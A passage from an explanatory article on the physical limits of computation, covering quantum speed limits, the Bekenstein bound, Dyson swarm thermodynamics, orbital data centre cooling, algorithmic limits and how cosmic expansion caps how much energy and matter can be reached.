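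Bremermann had reached a similar number in the 1960s. He combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h, or 1.4 × 10^50, bits per second. That is a quarter of the 4E/h limit for the same mass. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Its correct form relates the time for a change to the system's spread of energies. A system with a small mean energy can have a very large spread, so that relation alone does not give a maximum speed in terms of mean energy.

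The theorem limits how fast a system can change between orthogonal states, and many writers treat each such change as one computing step. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this reading can fail. He constructed theoretical systems whose computing steps per second grow without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. He argues that to cap computing speed, one must also assume limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel, both of which appear to exist.

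*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that real quantum computers reach the limit if E counts only the energy of the interactions that drive the logic gates. That definition leaves out nearly all of a computer's energy, which is in the mass of its atoms and does no computing. Noise can also keep a system below the limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit exactly, and the list excludes any system in which noise gives every possible state some probability.

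### Information in a given space

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981. In the form that *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives, the entropy S of a system satisfies

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

Here R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is its total energy, including the energy of its mass, ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the entropy into bits. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

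Bekenstein proposed his bound on entropy to preserve the second law of thermodynamics when matter falls into a black hole. The matter's entropy disappears from view, so the law holds only if the black hole's own entropy rises by at least as much. Yet the formula for the bound does not contain the gravitational constant, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the physics behind it is just quantum mechanics and special relativity.

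The exact meaning of the Bekenstein bound took decades to settle. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes counterexamples in which quantum fields confined to a small region have negative energy, which would make the permitted entropy negative. Counting the energy of the walls that confine the fields avoids this, but then it is unclear where the system ends and what its radius is. The physicist Horacio Casini found a provable version by comparing the contents of a region with empty space, which has quantum fluctuations of its own. A faint signal in a small region is hard to distinguish from those fluctuations, but more energy or a larger region makes the signal easier to distinguish.

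Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call it "folklore" that the bound limits every kind of information. They studied messages sent to an accelerating receiver, who has access to only part of space. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits. It failed for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for tasks such as checking whether two states match, unless the sender also faced limits on space and energy. A computer confined to a region both writes and reads information there, so this exception is unlikely to help it. Ordinary matter is in any case far from the bound, since a kilogram contains only about 10^25 atomic nuclei.

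### The one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd applied the limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy, mc², is 9 × 10^16 J, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory is limited by the greatest entropy that this much energy can have in a litre, which he calculated to be 2 × 10^31 bits. The computer reaches this maximum when all of its mass has turned into radiation, at 590 million kelvin. The Bekenstein bound permits far more bits, but only black holes are known to reach it.

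| One kilogram in the form of | Memory (bits) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling one litre | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^50 |
| A black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10^25 | about 10^40 |

Lloyd likens the laptop's memory to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Radiation with that energy density would exert a pressure of about 3 × 10^19 pascals, or 300 trillion atmospheres, which no known material could contain. Errors are just as serious a problem, because the laptop has to send information about them out through its surface, and at the laptop's temperature the surface can carry away only about one error per 10 billion operations. Even at that error rate, the laptop would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 W, slightly more than the Sun's output.

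Lloyd's estimate of the laptop's speed may also be too high because it leaves out limits on clocks. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of any clock, and that a computer cannot run faster than its clock allows. The resulting speed limits are a thousandth of Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billionth for serial computing, in which each step waits for the one before.

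The black hole in the table is even more speculative. Lloyd assumes that a black hole processes the information that falls in and returns it in the radiation it emits, and nobody knows how to program one or read out the answer. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after about 10^32 operations.

Ordinary matter looks more promising, because experimenters already store bits on single nuclei. Lloyd's estimate of 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of matter assumes one bit per nucleus and 10^15 operations per bit per second, roughly the rate that the electrical forces within atoms allow. But if the operations erase bits, heat would limit the computer to far lower speeds. If each operation erased one bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 W, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To stay below a kilowatt at Lloyd's speed, it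 could erase a bit in at most one of every 3 × 10^16 operations.

Getting data in and out would also be slow. Lloyd considers a memory of 10^23 bits and a connection that carries 10^12 bits per second. He estimates that reading the whole memory would take about 10,000 years, though dividing the memory size by the connection speed gives closer to 3,000.

### Using relativity to gain time

Less time can pass for a traveller who leaves at high speed and returns than for a computer left running at home, so the trip could shorten the traveller's wait for a result. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) examines how much anyone could gain from such schemes.

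In the simplest version, the computer coasts while the user accelerates steadily. Seen from the computer, the user moves away at nearly the speed of light, slows down, turns round and comes back just as fast. At an acceleration of one Earth gravity, a trip lasting 20 years for the user would give the computer about 30,000 years. The user would need to begin and end the trip with kinetic energy about 15,000 times the energy of their mass.

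Quantum theory adds a subtler obstacle. An accelerating observer finds empty space warm, a phenomenon known as the Unruh effect, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. If the user can survive temperatures up to T, Borsten and Kim find that the speed-up α over a time τ satisfies

ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

At 300 K the right-hand side is about 10^14 for each second of the user's time, so the formula allows a speed-up by a factor of e^(10^14) in one second. Reaching it would take an acceleration of nearly 10^22 Earth gravities. Real materials and energy supplies would fail long before the Unruh effect mattered.

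The result does exclude an infinite speed-up, which general relativity on its own appears to allow. One proposal sends the user into a rotating black hole while the computer stays outside. On reaching the hole's inner horizon, the user could receive signals from the whole infinite future of the outside world. But black holes evaporate. Surrounding the hole with warm radiation would prevent this, but sooner or later an unusually energetic particle would destroy the computer. The user would also burn up at the inner horizon, and so could not repeat the process. Another proposal uses anti-de Sitter space, a curved universe with a negative cosmological constant. It fails because the computer again spends an unlimited time in warm surroundings. Parts of the argument against an infinite speed-up rest on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity.

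Borsten and Kim also note that the Bekenstein bound has the same form as their own, with the logarithm of the number of memory states in place of ln α and the computer's diameter in place of τ. They treat the Bekenstein bound as the memory counterpart of their bound on running time.

Their analysis assumes that the user has a body. They acknowledge that a user made purely of information could travel as a light signal and experience no time on the way. A digital mind could more easily pause its own program until the answer is ready. Either way, the wait becomes shorter only for that mind, and the computer performs no additional operations.

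### Light delay

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 km in a second. To a mind that runs a million times faster than a human, that second feels like eleven and a half days.

| Distance to cross | Light takes | Felt at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A chip, 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| The Earth, 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours |
| Jupiter, 140,000 km | 0.5 seconds | 5 days |
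| A Dyson swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, 300 million km | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| The galaxy, 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

These are one-way times, so a question and its answer take twice as long. Signals are often slower in practice, because light in glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space.

Lloyd measures the effect of communication delay by dividing the time a signal needs to cross a computer by the time a bit needs to flip. The ratio is about 10^10 for the litre-sized laptop, so the machine suits only work that splits into many nearly independent parts. Compressing the computer lowers the ratio, to about one for a black hole, but also removes most of the memory.

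### Planet-sized computers

Sandberg's designs for planet-sized computers have to balance size, density, heat and delay. A larger machine has room for more hardware, but its signals have further to travel. Packing the hardware closer together shortens the delay but makes the machine harder to cool.

A solid computer the size of the Earth, shedding its heat to space from a surface at 300 K, could radiate 2.3 × 10^17 W. Spread through the whole volume, this allows only 0.2 milliwatts per cubic metre, whereas a human brain gives off about 20 W from little more than a litre. If the computer were solid diamond, one of the best conductors of heat, and relied on conduction alone, its centre would have to be about 700,000 K hotter than its surface to move that heat outward. A real design would need channels for pumped coolant, which would leave less room for hardware. The hardware would also have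 to withstand the pressure from gravity, which exceeds three million atmospheres at the Earth's centre.

Halving the radius while keeping the same hardware and power would halve the time signals take to cross. The surface area would fall to a quarter, so the surface temperature must rise by 41%, to 424 K, to radiate the same power. The Landauer limit would rise by the same percentage.

How much faster a larger computer can run depends on its hardware. With ordinary chips, the computing rate is proportional to power. A sphere at a fixed temperature can shed heat in proportion to its surface area, so doubling its radius quadruples the rate. With slow reversible devices, the rate is proportional to the square root of the product of power and the number of devices, so doubling the radius multiplies the rate by 5.7. Signals take twice as long to cross the larger machine in both cases, so reversible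 hardware gains more computing for the same added delay.

Designers can avoid the hot interior by splitting the planet into many small machines, each with its own surface facing space. But the machines must be well apart to avoid heating one another, which lengthens the delays again.

### One mind or many

The human brain offers a rough guide to how much delay a single mind can tolerate. Even fairly fast nerve signals take around ten milliseconds to cross the brain, and light travels 3,000 km in that time. A digital mind running at human speed could therefore spread over a continent without longer internal delays than a brain has. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit within three metres to keep those delays the same relative to its speed.

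Heat makes such a compact mind hard to build. Sharma's working figures are 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain and 10^12 FLOP/J for hardware, so a mind running at a million times human speed would draw ten gigawatts. To radiate that much power, a sphere three metres across would need a surface at about 8,900 K, which is hotter than the Sun's. The best 16-bit efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect from conventional chips would lower the power to 34 megawatts, but the surface would still have to be over 2,000 K unless a coolant carried the heat elsewhere.

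At the other extreme, a single mind could extend across a Dyson swarm if it thought slowly enough. For its internal delays to be as short relative to its thoughts as a brain's are, one second of its experience would have to last 28 hours. For a mind spanning the galaxy, it would have to last ten million years. Physics doesn't forbid such minds, and their slowness would suit reversible hardware, but they could not respond to fast events.

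A star-sized computer built for fast thought will therefore behave as many loosely linked minds. Each mind, a few metres or kilometres across, can be as closely integrated as a brain, but a message to the far side of the swarm may feel as if it takes decades to arrive. By then the sender and receiver could each have changed a great deal. The minds may still agree, because copies of one program can follow a shared plan without exchanging messages. But the delay prevents them from pooling new information quickly, which also affects whether one authority could govern them.

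### Better algorithms

Physical limits cap the number of operations a computer can perform, but what it can solve also depends on how many steps each problem needs. If that number stays fixed, extra hardware may help little, as brute-force search, which tries every possibility in turn, shows. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values. With 10^120 operations, by one estimate all that the observable universe could have performed so far, a search could cover every key of up to about 400 bits. Ten times as many operations would add only about three bits. A hundred billion star-sized computers could search keys only about 37 bits longer than one could.

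A quantum computer can search N possibilities in roughly √N steps using a method that Lov Grover found in 1996, so 10^120 steps are enough to search all strings of about 800 bits. Theorists have proved that no quantum method does substantially better if the only way to learn about a possibility is to test it, but in most real problems there are other ways to narrow the search.

Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026) reports that an AI-generated proof from October 2026 lowers the exponent to just over 2.25. If every step took equally long, this would make the multiplication about 30,000 times faster when n is a million, but methods of this kind usually require so much extra work that they are faster only for enormous tables.

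The clearest recent case is 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The task is to determine whether some combination of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If it is true, better methods could slow the growth, but the number of steps would still increase exponentially with n.

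An OpenAI model disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic soon released a refutation of its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the new running time. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is 2 to the power

O(n log log n / √log n)

where O means "at most a constant times". The fraction that multiplies n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. A version with a slightly weaker running time has passed the proof checker Lean. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, and they have now lost that support. One was that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time.

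However, the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.43 for 10^120. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version of the algorithm that attains the stated running time remains an exhaustive search until the input reaches 2^131,071 variables and clauses, whereas 10^120 is only about 2^399. No physical computer could store such an input, so this algorithm will not help a civilization of any size.

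Older methods can solve any 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 1.31^n steps, which raises the limit for 10^120 operations from 400 variables to about 1,000. Practical programs routinely handle far more variables by exploiting regularities in engineering problems. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs.

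The same post notes that whether P equals NP remains an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that fast, including 3-SAT. If P equals NP, every problem in NP has an algorithm that avoids exponential growth, though the power could be too high for the algorithm to be useful. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle whether P equals NP, because the running time of the algorithm it relies on still grows faster than any fixed power.

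Some problems remain hard even with the best possible algorithm. Mathematicians have proved that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, the number of steps needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board.

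## Computing with the power of a star

A Dyson swarm that captured the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10^26 W would have to shed the same power as waste heat, because nothing can store energy at that rate for long. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) gives the capacity of chemical stores as only about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 J) per atom. A battery with the mass of the Earth would be full after about sixteen hours of the Sun's output.

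Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,770 K. The swarm's collectors absorb it and turn most of it into electricity. Computers turn the electricity into heat as they erase bits, and radiators at a much lower temperature T send the heat into space as infrared light. The amount of energy stays the same, but its entropy rises. If T is 300 K, about nineteen infrared photons leave for every photon of sunlight that arrives.

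### The most bits a swarm can erase

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) derives the highest rate at which such a swarm could erase bits. It treats the swarm as a thin shell of radius R around a star with radius R*, surface temperature T* and power output L, and assumes that both radiate as blackbodies, which are ideal emitters.

1. The shell sheds all the energy it receives, so L = 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 W/m²K⁴. The star obeys the same law, so T = T*√(R*/R). A shell four times as wide is half as hot.
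2. Blackbody radiation that carries power L at temperature T also carries entropy, at a rate of (4/3)L/T. Starlight therefore brings in (4/3)L/T* each second, and the waste heat takes out (4/3)L/T.
3. The difference, (4/3)L(1/T − 1/T*), is the entropy that the machinery creates each second. In the best case, bit erasure creates all of it.
4. Each erasure creates at least k ln 2 of entropy. Dividing by this gives the maximum number of erasures per second:

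r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

The middle factor is the number of erasures the star's power could drive if all of it went into erasing bits at the Landauer limit. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of the heat taken in at T* that an ideal engine can turn into work when it sheds the rest at T. For the Sun and a shell at 300 K, it is 95%. The other 5% has to carry away the entropy that arrived with the sunlight.

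The factor of 4/3 is consistent with the Landauer limit, even though it lowers the average energy per erasure to three-quarters of kT ln 2. Wright explains it by imagining a radiator that starts out very cold and warms up as the computer adds heat in small batches. The early batches leave at low temperatures, where a joule of heat carries more entropy. Each batch obeys the Landauer limit at its own temperature, and their entropy adds up to 4/3 of L/T. A swarm whose chips all shed heat at the same temperature would not get the extra factor, because a warm surface facing empty space creates the additional entropy by radiating. Garrett leaves the factor out and calls the result conservative.

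The table applies the formula to the Sun. An astronomical unit (au) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| | Shell at 300 K | Shell at 12 K |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 1.7 au | 1,080 au |
| Carnot efficiency | 94.8% | 99.8% |
| Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 1.1 × 10^-22 J |
| Maximum erasures per second | 1.7 × 10^47 | 4.4 × 10^48 |

The colder shell erases 26 times as many bits with the same sunlight, but it has 390,000 times the surface area.

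Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, reach a similar figure with a shorter calculation. They divide 90% of the Sun's output by the Landauer limit at 290 K, which gives about 10^47 erasures per second. Wright's formula gives 40% more at that temperature, mostly because of the 4/3. Scharf and Witkowski then assume about 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, based on 32-bit numbers, and get a ceiling of 10^44 FLOP/s. Even at the best 16-bit efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect from conventional chips, the Sun's output would support only about 10^41 FLOP/s.

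Wright's rate is an upper limit, and real swarms would fall short of it. Panels normally radiate some heat back towards the star. Wright avoids this loss with optical circulators, which send light along different paths depending on its direction of travel, and he treats them as proof that physics allows the loss to be avoided. A more practical kind of heat engine has an efficiency of 1 − √(T/T*), which would cut the rate at 300 K by about a fifth. Satellites on random orbits would also shade one another. If their total area equalled that of a complete shell, they would catch only 63% of the light. Wright finds that such a computing swarm does best at about 70% of the radius of a shell with the same area, where it has roughly twice the area needed to surround the star.

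The formula counts erasures, so it does not limit the number of operations in a reversible computer, as Wright acknowledges in a footnote.

### Nested shells

In Bradbury's "Matrioshka brain", named after nested Russian dolls, the innermost swarm absorbs starlight and runs hot, and each swarm farther out absorbs the waste heat of the one inside it and runs cooler. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a post on the Extropians mailing list, places each swarm as close to the star as its materials can stand, to keep signal delays short. The candidate materials range from titanium carbide to silicon. The outermost swarm would radiate at close to the temperature of the cosmic microwave background.

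Wright shows that nesting shells gains nothing for computers at the Landauer limit, even though it puts waste heat to use. Suppose one shell around the Sun runs at 1,000 K and another, outside it, at 300 K. The inner shell can erase 4.4 × 10^46 bits per second. The outer shell now receives its light from a source at 1,000 K, so its Carnot efficiency falls from 95% to 70%, and it can erase 1.24 × 10^47 bits per second. Together they erase 1.7 × 10^47 bits per second, exactly what the outer shell could do alone. The temperature of the inner shell always cancels out of the sum. With the more practical engines, nesting lowers the total from 1.4 × 10^47 for the single shell to 1.1 × 10^47 for the pair.

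This result depends on erasing a bit taking more energy in the hotter shell. Hardware that uses far more energy than the Landauer limit might use the same amount per operation at any temperature, and Wright notes that nesting could then be worthwhile. Each shell's waste heat can still do work in the next, cooler shell. Shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could therefore do about 3.6 times as much work in total as the star supplies energy, without violating the conservation of energy.

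The coldest shells need nearly all the material, so the improvement that takes the least material is to add a hot shell. Adding a 1,000 K shell inside a 300 K one would increase the work by about 60% and the total area by less than 1%. The builders would need computers that run at 1,000 K without using more energy per operation, and no present chip can do that.

### Small and hot, or large and cold

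Wright and Garrett agree that a swarm that already captures all of a star's light erases more bits the colder it runs. They disagree about which temperature to expect, because a cold swarm needs an enormous radiating surface. By Garrett's figures, a flat panel that radiates from both faces needs about 0.001 m² for each watt at 300 K, 11 m² at 30 K and 425 m² at 12 K. At 2.7 K no area is large enough, since the panel would absorb as much from the cosmic microwave background as it emitted. Within the disc of the Milky Way, starlight raises the practical minimum to about 3.5 to 4 K.

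Wright argues that obtaining material would take resources, so builders would keep their swarms fairly small and warm. If a shell's mass is proportional to its area, the rate of computing grows only as the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass raises the rate by about 19%, and a builder would need sixteen times the mass to double the rate.

Builders with too little material to surround the star would do best to place it close to the star, where the light is strongest. For a single computing satellite, Wright's formula gives an optimal distance of 16/9 of the star's radius from its centre. At that distance from the Sun, the satellite would reach about 4,300 K, hot enough to melt nearly every known material, so in practice the best orbit is the closest one the hardware can survive.

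Garrett argues for cold swarms, which he calls Slysh haloes after V. I. Slysh, who proposed looking for cold Dyson spheres in 1985. They would consist of computers spread thinly through the outer parts of a planetary system, at 5 to 28 K. Around a star like the Sun, these temperatures occur roughly 100 to 3,000 au out. A joule is enough for 25 times as many erasures at 12 K as at 300 K, and the computers would need no refrigeration, even for superconductors. Niobium, for example, becomes superconducting at 9.3 K, the temperature of an object about 900 au from the Sun.

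Sunlight at 550 au is weak, about 5 milliwatts per square metre, but the swarm needs no extra area to collect it. A sheet that absorbs sunlight on one face and radiates from both settles at the temperature where it emits as much power as it absorbs. If the computers run at that temperature, a sheet large enough to collect their power is also exactly large enough to radiate their heat, at any distance from the star.

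The mass of the swarm is then the area of the sheet multiplied by its mass per square metre. Garrett assumes a film of 5 g/m², within the range of present solar sails. The table gives his masses at 12 K, with the same calculation for 300 K added for comparison.

| Power to shed | Film at 12 K | Equivalent of the 12 K mass | Film at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 W (humanity today) | 4 × 10^13 kg | a fifth of Halley's Comet | 1 × 10^8 kg |
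| 3.8 × 10^22 W (a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output) | 8 × 10^22 kg | 1.3 times the Kuiper belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune | 2 × 10^17 kg |
| 5.7 × 10^23 W (all the light of a small red dwarf star) | 1.2 × 10^24 kg | a fifth of the Earth | 3 × 10^18 kg |
| 3.8 × 10^26 W (all sunlight) | 8 × 10^26 kg | 0.4 of Jupiter | 2 × 10^21 kg |

These masses apply to open swarms. A closed shell can shed heat only outwards, so it would need twice as much film.

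The mass depends on the power, not on the size of the orbit, so dim stars take much less material to surround. The structure around the red dwarf in the table could also be compact, because the star's surroundings are at 12 K at 21 au, about as far out as Uranus is from the Sun. Scharf and Witkowski suggest using even dimmer objects, brown dwarfs, which are too small to sustain ordinary fusion. A structure 0.1 au from a brown dwarf would run at about 50 to 160 K and use 1% of the material of one at 1 au. The power would also be lower, at 10^21 to 10^23 W.

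### What decides between them

A panel sheds heat per square metre in proportion to T⁴, and erasing a bit takes energy in proportion to T, so the number of bits a square metre can erase each second grows roughly as T³. A panel at 300 K erases about 15,000 times as many bits per second as the same panel at 12 K, but only about 1/25 as many per joule. Hot designs are therefore better if material is the scarcer resource, and cold ones are better if energy is.

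The numbers support Wright's argument as long as some starlight goes uncaptured. In the second row of Garrett's table, 8 × 10^22 kg of film at 12 K captures a ten-thousandth of the sunlight, enough to erase 4 × 10^44 bits per second. If the same film were moved inwards, to somewhere between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, it could capture all the sunlight at about 120 K and erase 4 × 10^47 bits per second, close to a thousand times as many.

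This is a problem for Garrett's haloes, most of which would use only a small part of their star's light. Their builders would have plenty of energy and would gain more by moving closer to the star. A sparse, cold swarm still makes sense if its hardware fails when warm, as superconductors do, or if it runs on a limited store of fuel. Garrett's model allows for sources of energy other than starlight. He also argues that material would be easy to get, because a halo could use the small icy bodies already orbiting at those distances. That removes an objection to a cold swarm, but the same bodies could supply film for a warmer one.

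Once a swarm captures all the light, extra film can only make it larger and colder, which makes Garrett's argument much stronger. A mass of film equal to Ceres, the largest asteroid, could capture all sunlight at about 370 K, and an Earth mass could do it at 41 K. The colder swarm would contain more than 6,000 times the material but erase only about ten times as many bits. A civilization that expected to keep computing for billions of years might still think the extra material worthwhile, since it would build the swarm once and benefit for as long as the star lasted. Garrett accepts that nobody can know in advance whether mass or energy would be the tighter limit. Telescope searches for waste heat have concentrated on the warm designs.

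Cold designs also depend on hardware that works close to the Landauer limit. If the energy per operation were fixed, as it roughly is on ordinary chips, cooling a shell from 300 K to 12 K would raise its computing output by only 5%, the gain in Carnot efficiency. The cold swarm would also be slower to coordinate, because light takes about six days to cross one orbiting at 550 au, compared with 17 minutes at the Earth's distance.

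Thinner film would reduce the mass needed for cold swarms, but only up to a point. Sunlight pushes outwards on a panel, and both this push and the Sun's gravity weaken with the square of the distance, so their ratio is the same everywhere. For Garrett's film, the push cancels about 15% of the Sun's gravity. For a film lighter than about 0.8 g/m², the push would exceed gravity, so the film could not stay in any orbit. Reprocessing all sunlight at 12 K would therefore take at least about 20 Earth masses of film. Garrett's 5 g/m² is optimistic, because supports would add to it and existing films contain no computers.

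### Heat removal in orbital data centres

Companies that want to put AI data centres in orbit face a small version of the same problem. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google and Starcloud among those working on them. Google's plan, Project Suncatcher, would put its own AI chips on fleets of solar-powered satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes an example cluster of 81 satellites, two kilometres across and 650 km up. The satellites would follow the boundary between day and night, where their solar panels would get almost constant sunlight. Heat pipes would carry heat from the chips to radiators. Neighbouring satellites would be 100 to 200 metres apart, and the team notes that satellites in denser formations would have to avoid blocking one another's waste heat.

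Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* what this means for a satellite whose computers draw one megawatt.

- Pumps, power conversion and other equipment add 25%, so the satellite has to shed 1.25 megawatts.
- At 350 K (77 °C), its radiators emit about 650 W/m². They also absorb about 150 W/m² from their surroundings, including the Sun and the Earth, which leaves 500 W/m² for cooling.
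- The satellite therefore needs 2,500 m² of radiator. At 5 kg/m², this weighs 12.5 tonnes.

It also needs 5,640 m² of solar panels, which weigh about 17 tonnes. The rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59 tonnes. Debris is more likely to puncture a larger radiator, so designers have to divide it into sections that they can shut off separately, which adds weight.

By Turyshev's formula, lowering the radiators to 300 K would increase their area to about 6,200 m². The Landauer limit would fall by 14%, but that makes no difference to chips that use at least ten thousand times as much energy. Raising the radiators to 400 K would reduce the area to 1,300 m², but the chips would have to be even hotter, because heat flows only from hot to cold. With the radiators at 350 K, the chips are already close to the highest temperature that fast processors tolerate. *Operations, Maintenance,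 and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists this temperature limit among the constraints that better operating methods cannot remove.

Sunlight in orbit is free but mass is expensive, so engineers want their radiators as hot as the chips allow. Wright gives the same reason for small, hot swarms. Turyshev estimates that a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt could match the cost of power and buildings on the ground only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. Launch alone now costs about $3,360 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, according to Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if SpaceX keeps cutting them at its past rate as it launches more.

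Lighter designs would help too. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining solar cells, chips and radiator in a single panel, much like the sheets in Garrett's haloes. But Garrett's film weighs a thousandth as much per square metre as Turyshev's radiators. Part of this difference is justified because each square metre at 12 K has to shed only about 2 milliwatts and would not need pumped coolant. If the film weighed as much per square metre as Turyshev's radiators, reprocessing all sunlight would take about a third of the Earth's mass at 300 K and 0.4 of the Sun's mass at 12 K.

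## How much energy and matter can be reached

A civilization that wants more energy than a complete swarm around the Sun provides can spread to other stars or get more energy out of each kilogram of matter than a star does. Ord (2021) calculates how far a civilization could spread in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

| Region | Galaxies | Power of its starlight |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | – | 3.8 × 10^26 W |
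| The Milky Way | 1 | 4 × 10^37 W |
| The Local Group | 55 | roughly 10^38 W |
| The reachable universe | about 20 billion | 4 × 10^46 W |

The Local Group consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and 53 smaller galaxies, all held together by gravity. The reachable universe contains every galaxy that a craft leaving now, at close to the speed of light, could ever reach. Its 20 billion galaxies together give off only a billion times as much light as the Milky Way, because most galaxies are much smaller than ours. This estimate of their light is rough. Ord also estimates that the region has between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, and even the lower number would give four times that much light if those stars were as bright on average as the Milky Way's.

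### Why expansion limits travel

The space between groups of galaxies is stretching, and the stretching has been speeding up for about the last six billion years. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and does not thin out as space grows. If they are right, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

A light signal that leaves today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The signal covers one light-year per year, but once the distances between galaxies have doubled, each light-year of travel takes it only half as far, measured in today's distances. If distances doubled every 12 billion years, the signal would cross 8.65 billion light-years of today's distances in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on, and the total would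 never exceed 17.3 billion light-years. The actual limit is lower because space is currently expanding at a slightly higher percentage rate than it will in the long run.

Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in long-exposure images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Astronomers can see them only because their light set out billions of years ago. By Ord's figures, fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are still reachable. Some of the reachable galaxies are receding faster than light, but a signal can still catch them because the expansion also carries the signal along.

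The horizon moves inwards by about one light-year per year on today's map, so about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total, drop out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left. Ord concludes there is little reason to hurry. If a year of extra preparation improved the speed of the craft or the chance of success by even one part in five billion, it would make up for the galaxies lost.

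Speed matters much more than the departure date. A craft that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light does, so it can reach only an eighth of the volume that light can. At a tenth of the speed of light, it can reach a thousandth.

The parts of a civilization this large could not all stay in contact. A signal can make a round trip only to places within half the horizon distance, a region with about two billion galaxies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that when a civilization expands at close to the speed of light, most of its final volume consists of colonies that can never send a signal home. A civilization's descendants can therefore reach much more energy in total than anyone can bring together in one place.

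All these figures assume that the density of dark energy stays constant. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) notes that a varying density would change the future of the expansion. Ord describes three alternatives. If dark energy thins out slowly enough for the expansion to keep accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If it thins out faster, the acceleration stops and there is no horizon, though most matter might decay before anyone arrived. If it grows denser, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms. The measurements Ord cites are consistent with a constant density but do not exclude the alternatives.

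### Launching probes to every reachable galaxy

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to send probes from a single solar system to every galaxy they could reach.

1. Machines build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw material into orbit.
2. Factories turn the material into a Dyson swarm. Each batch of collectors takes five years to make and put in place, and its power then speeds up the mining. Growth is exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.
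3. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as magnetic coilguns, so the probes need no fuel for their departure.
4. The probes coast between galaxies for up to billions of years.
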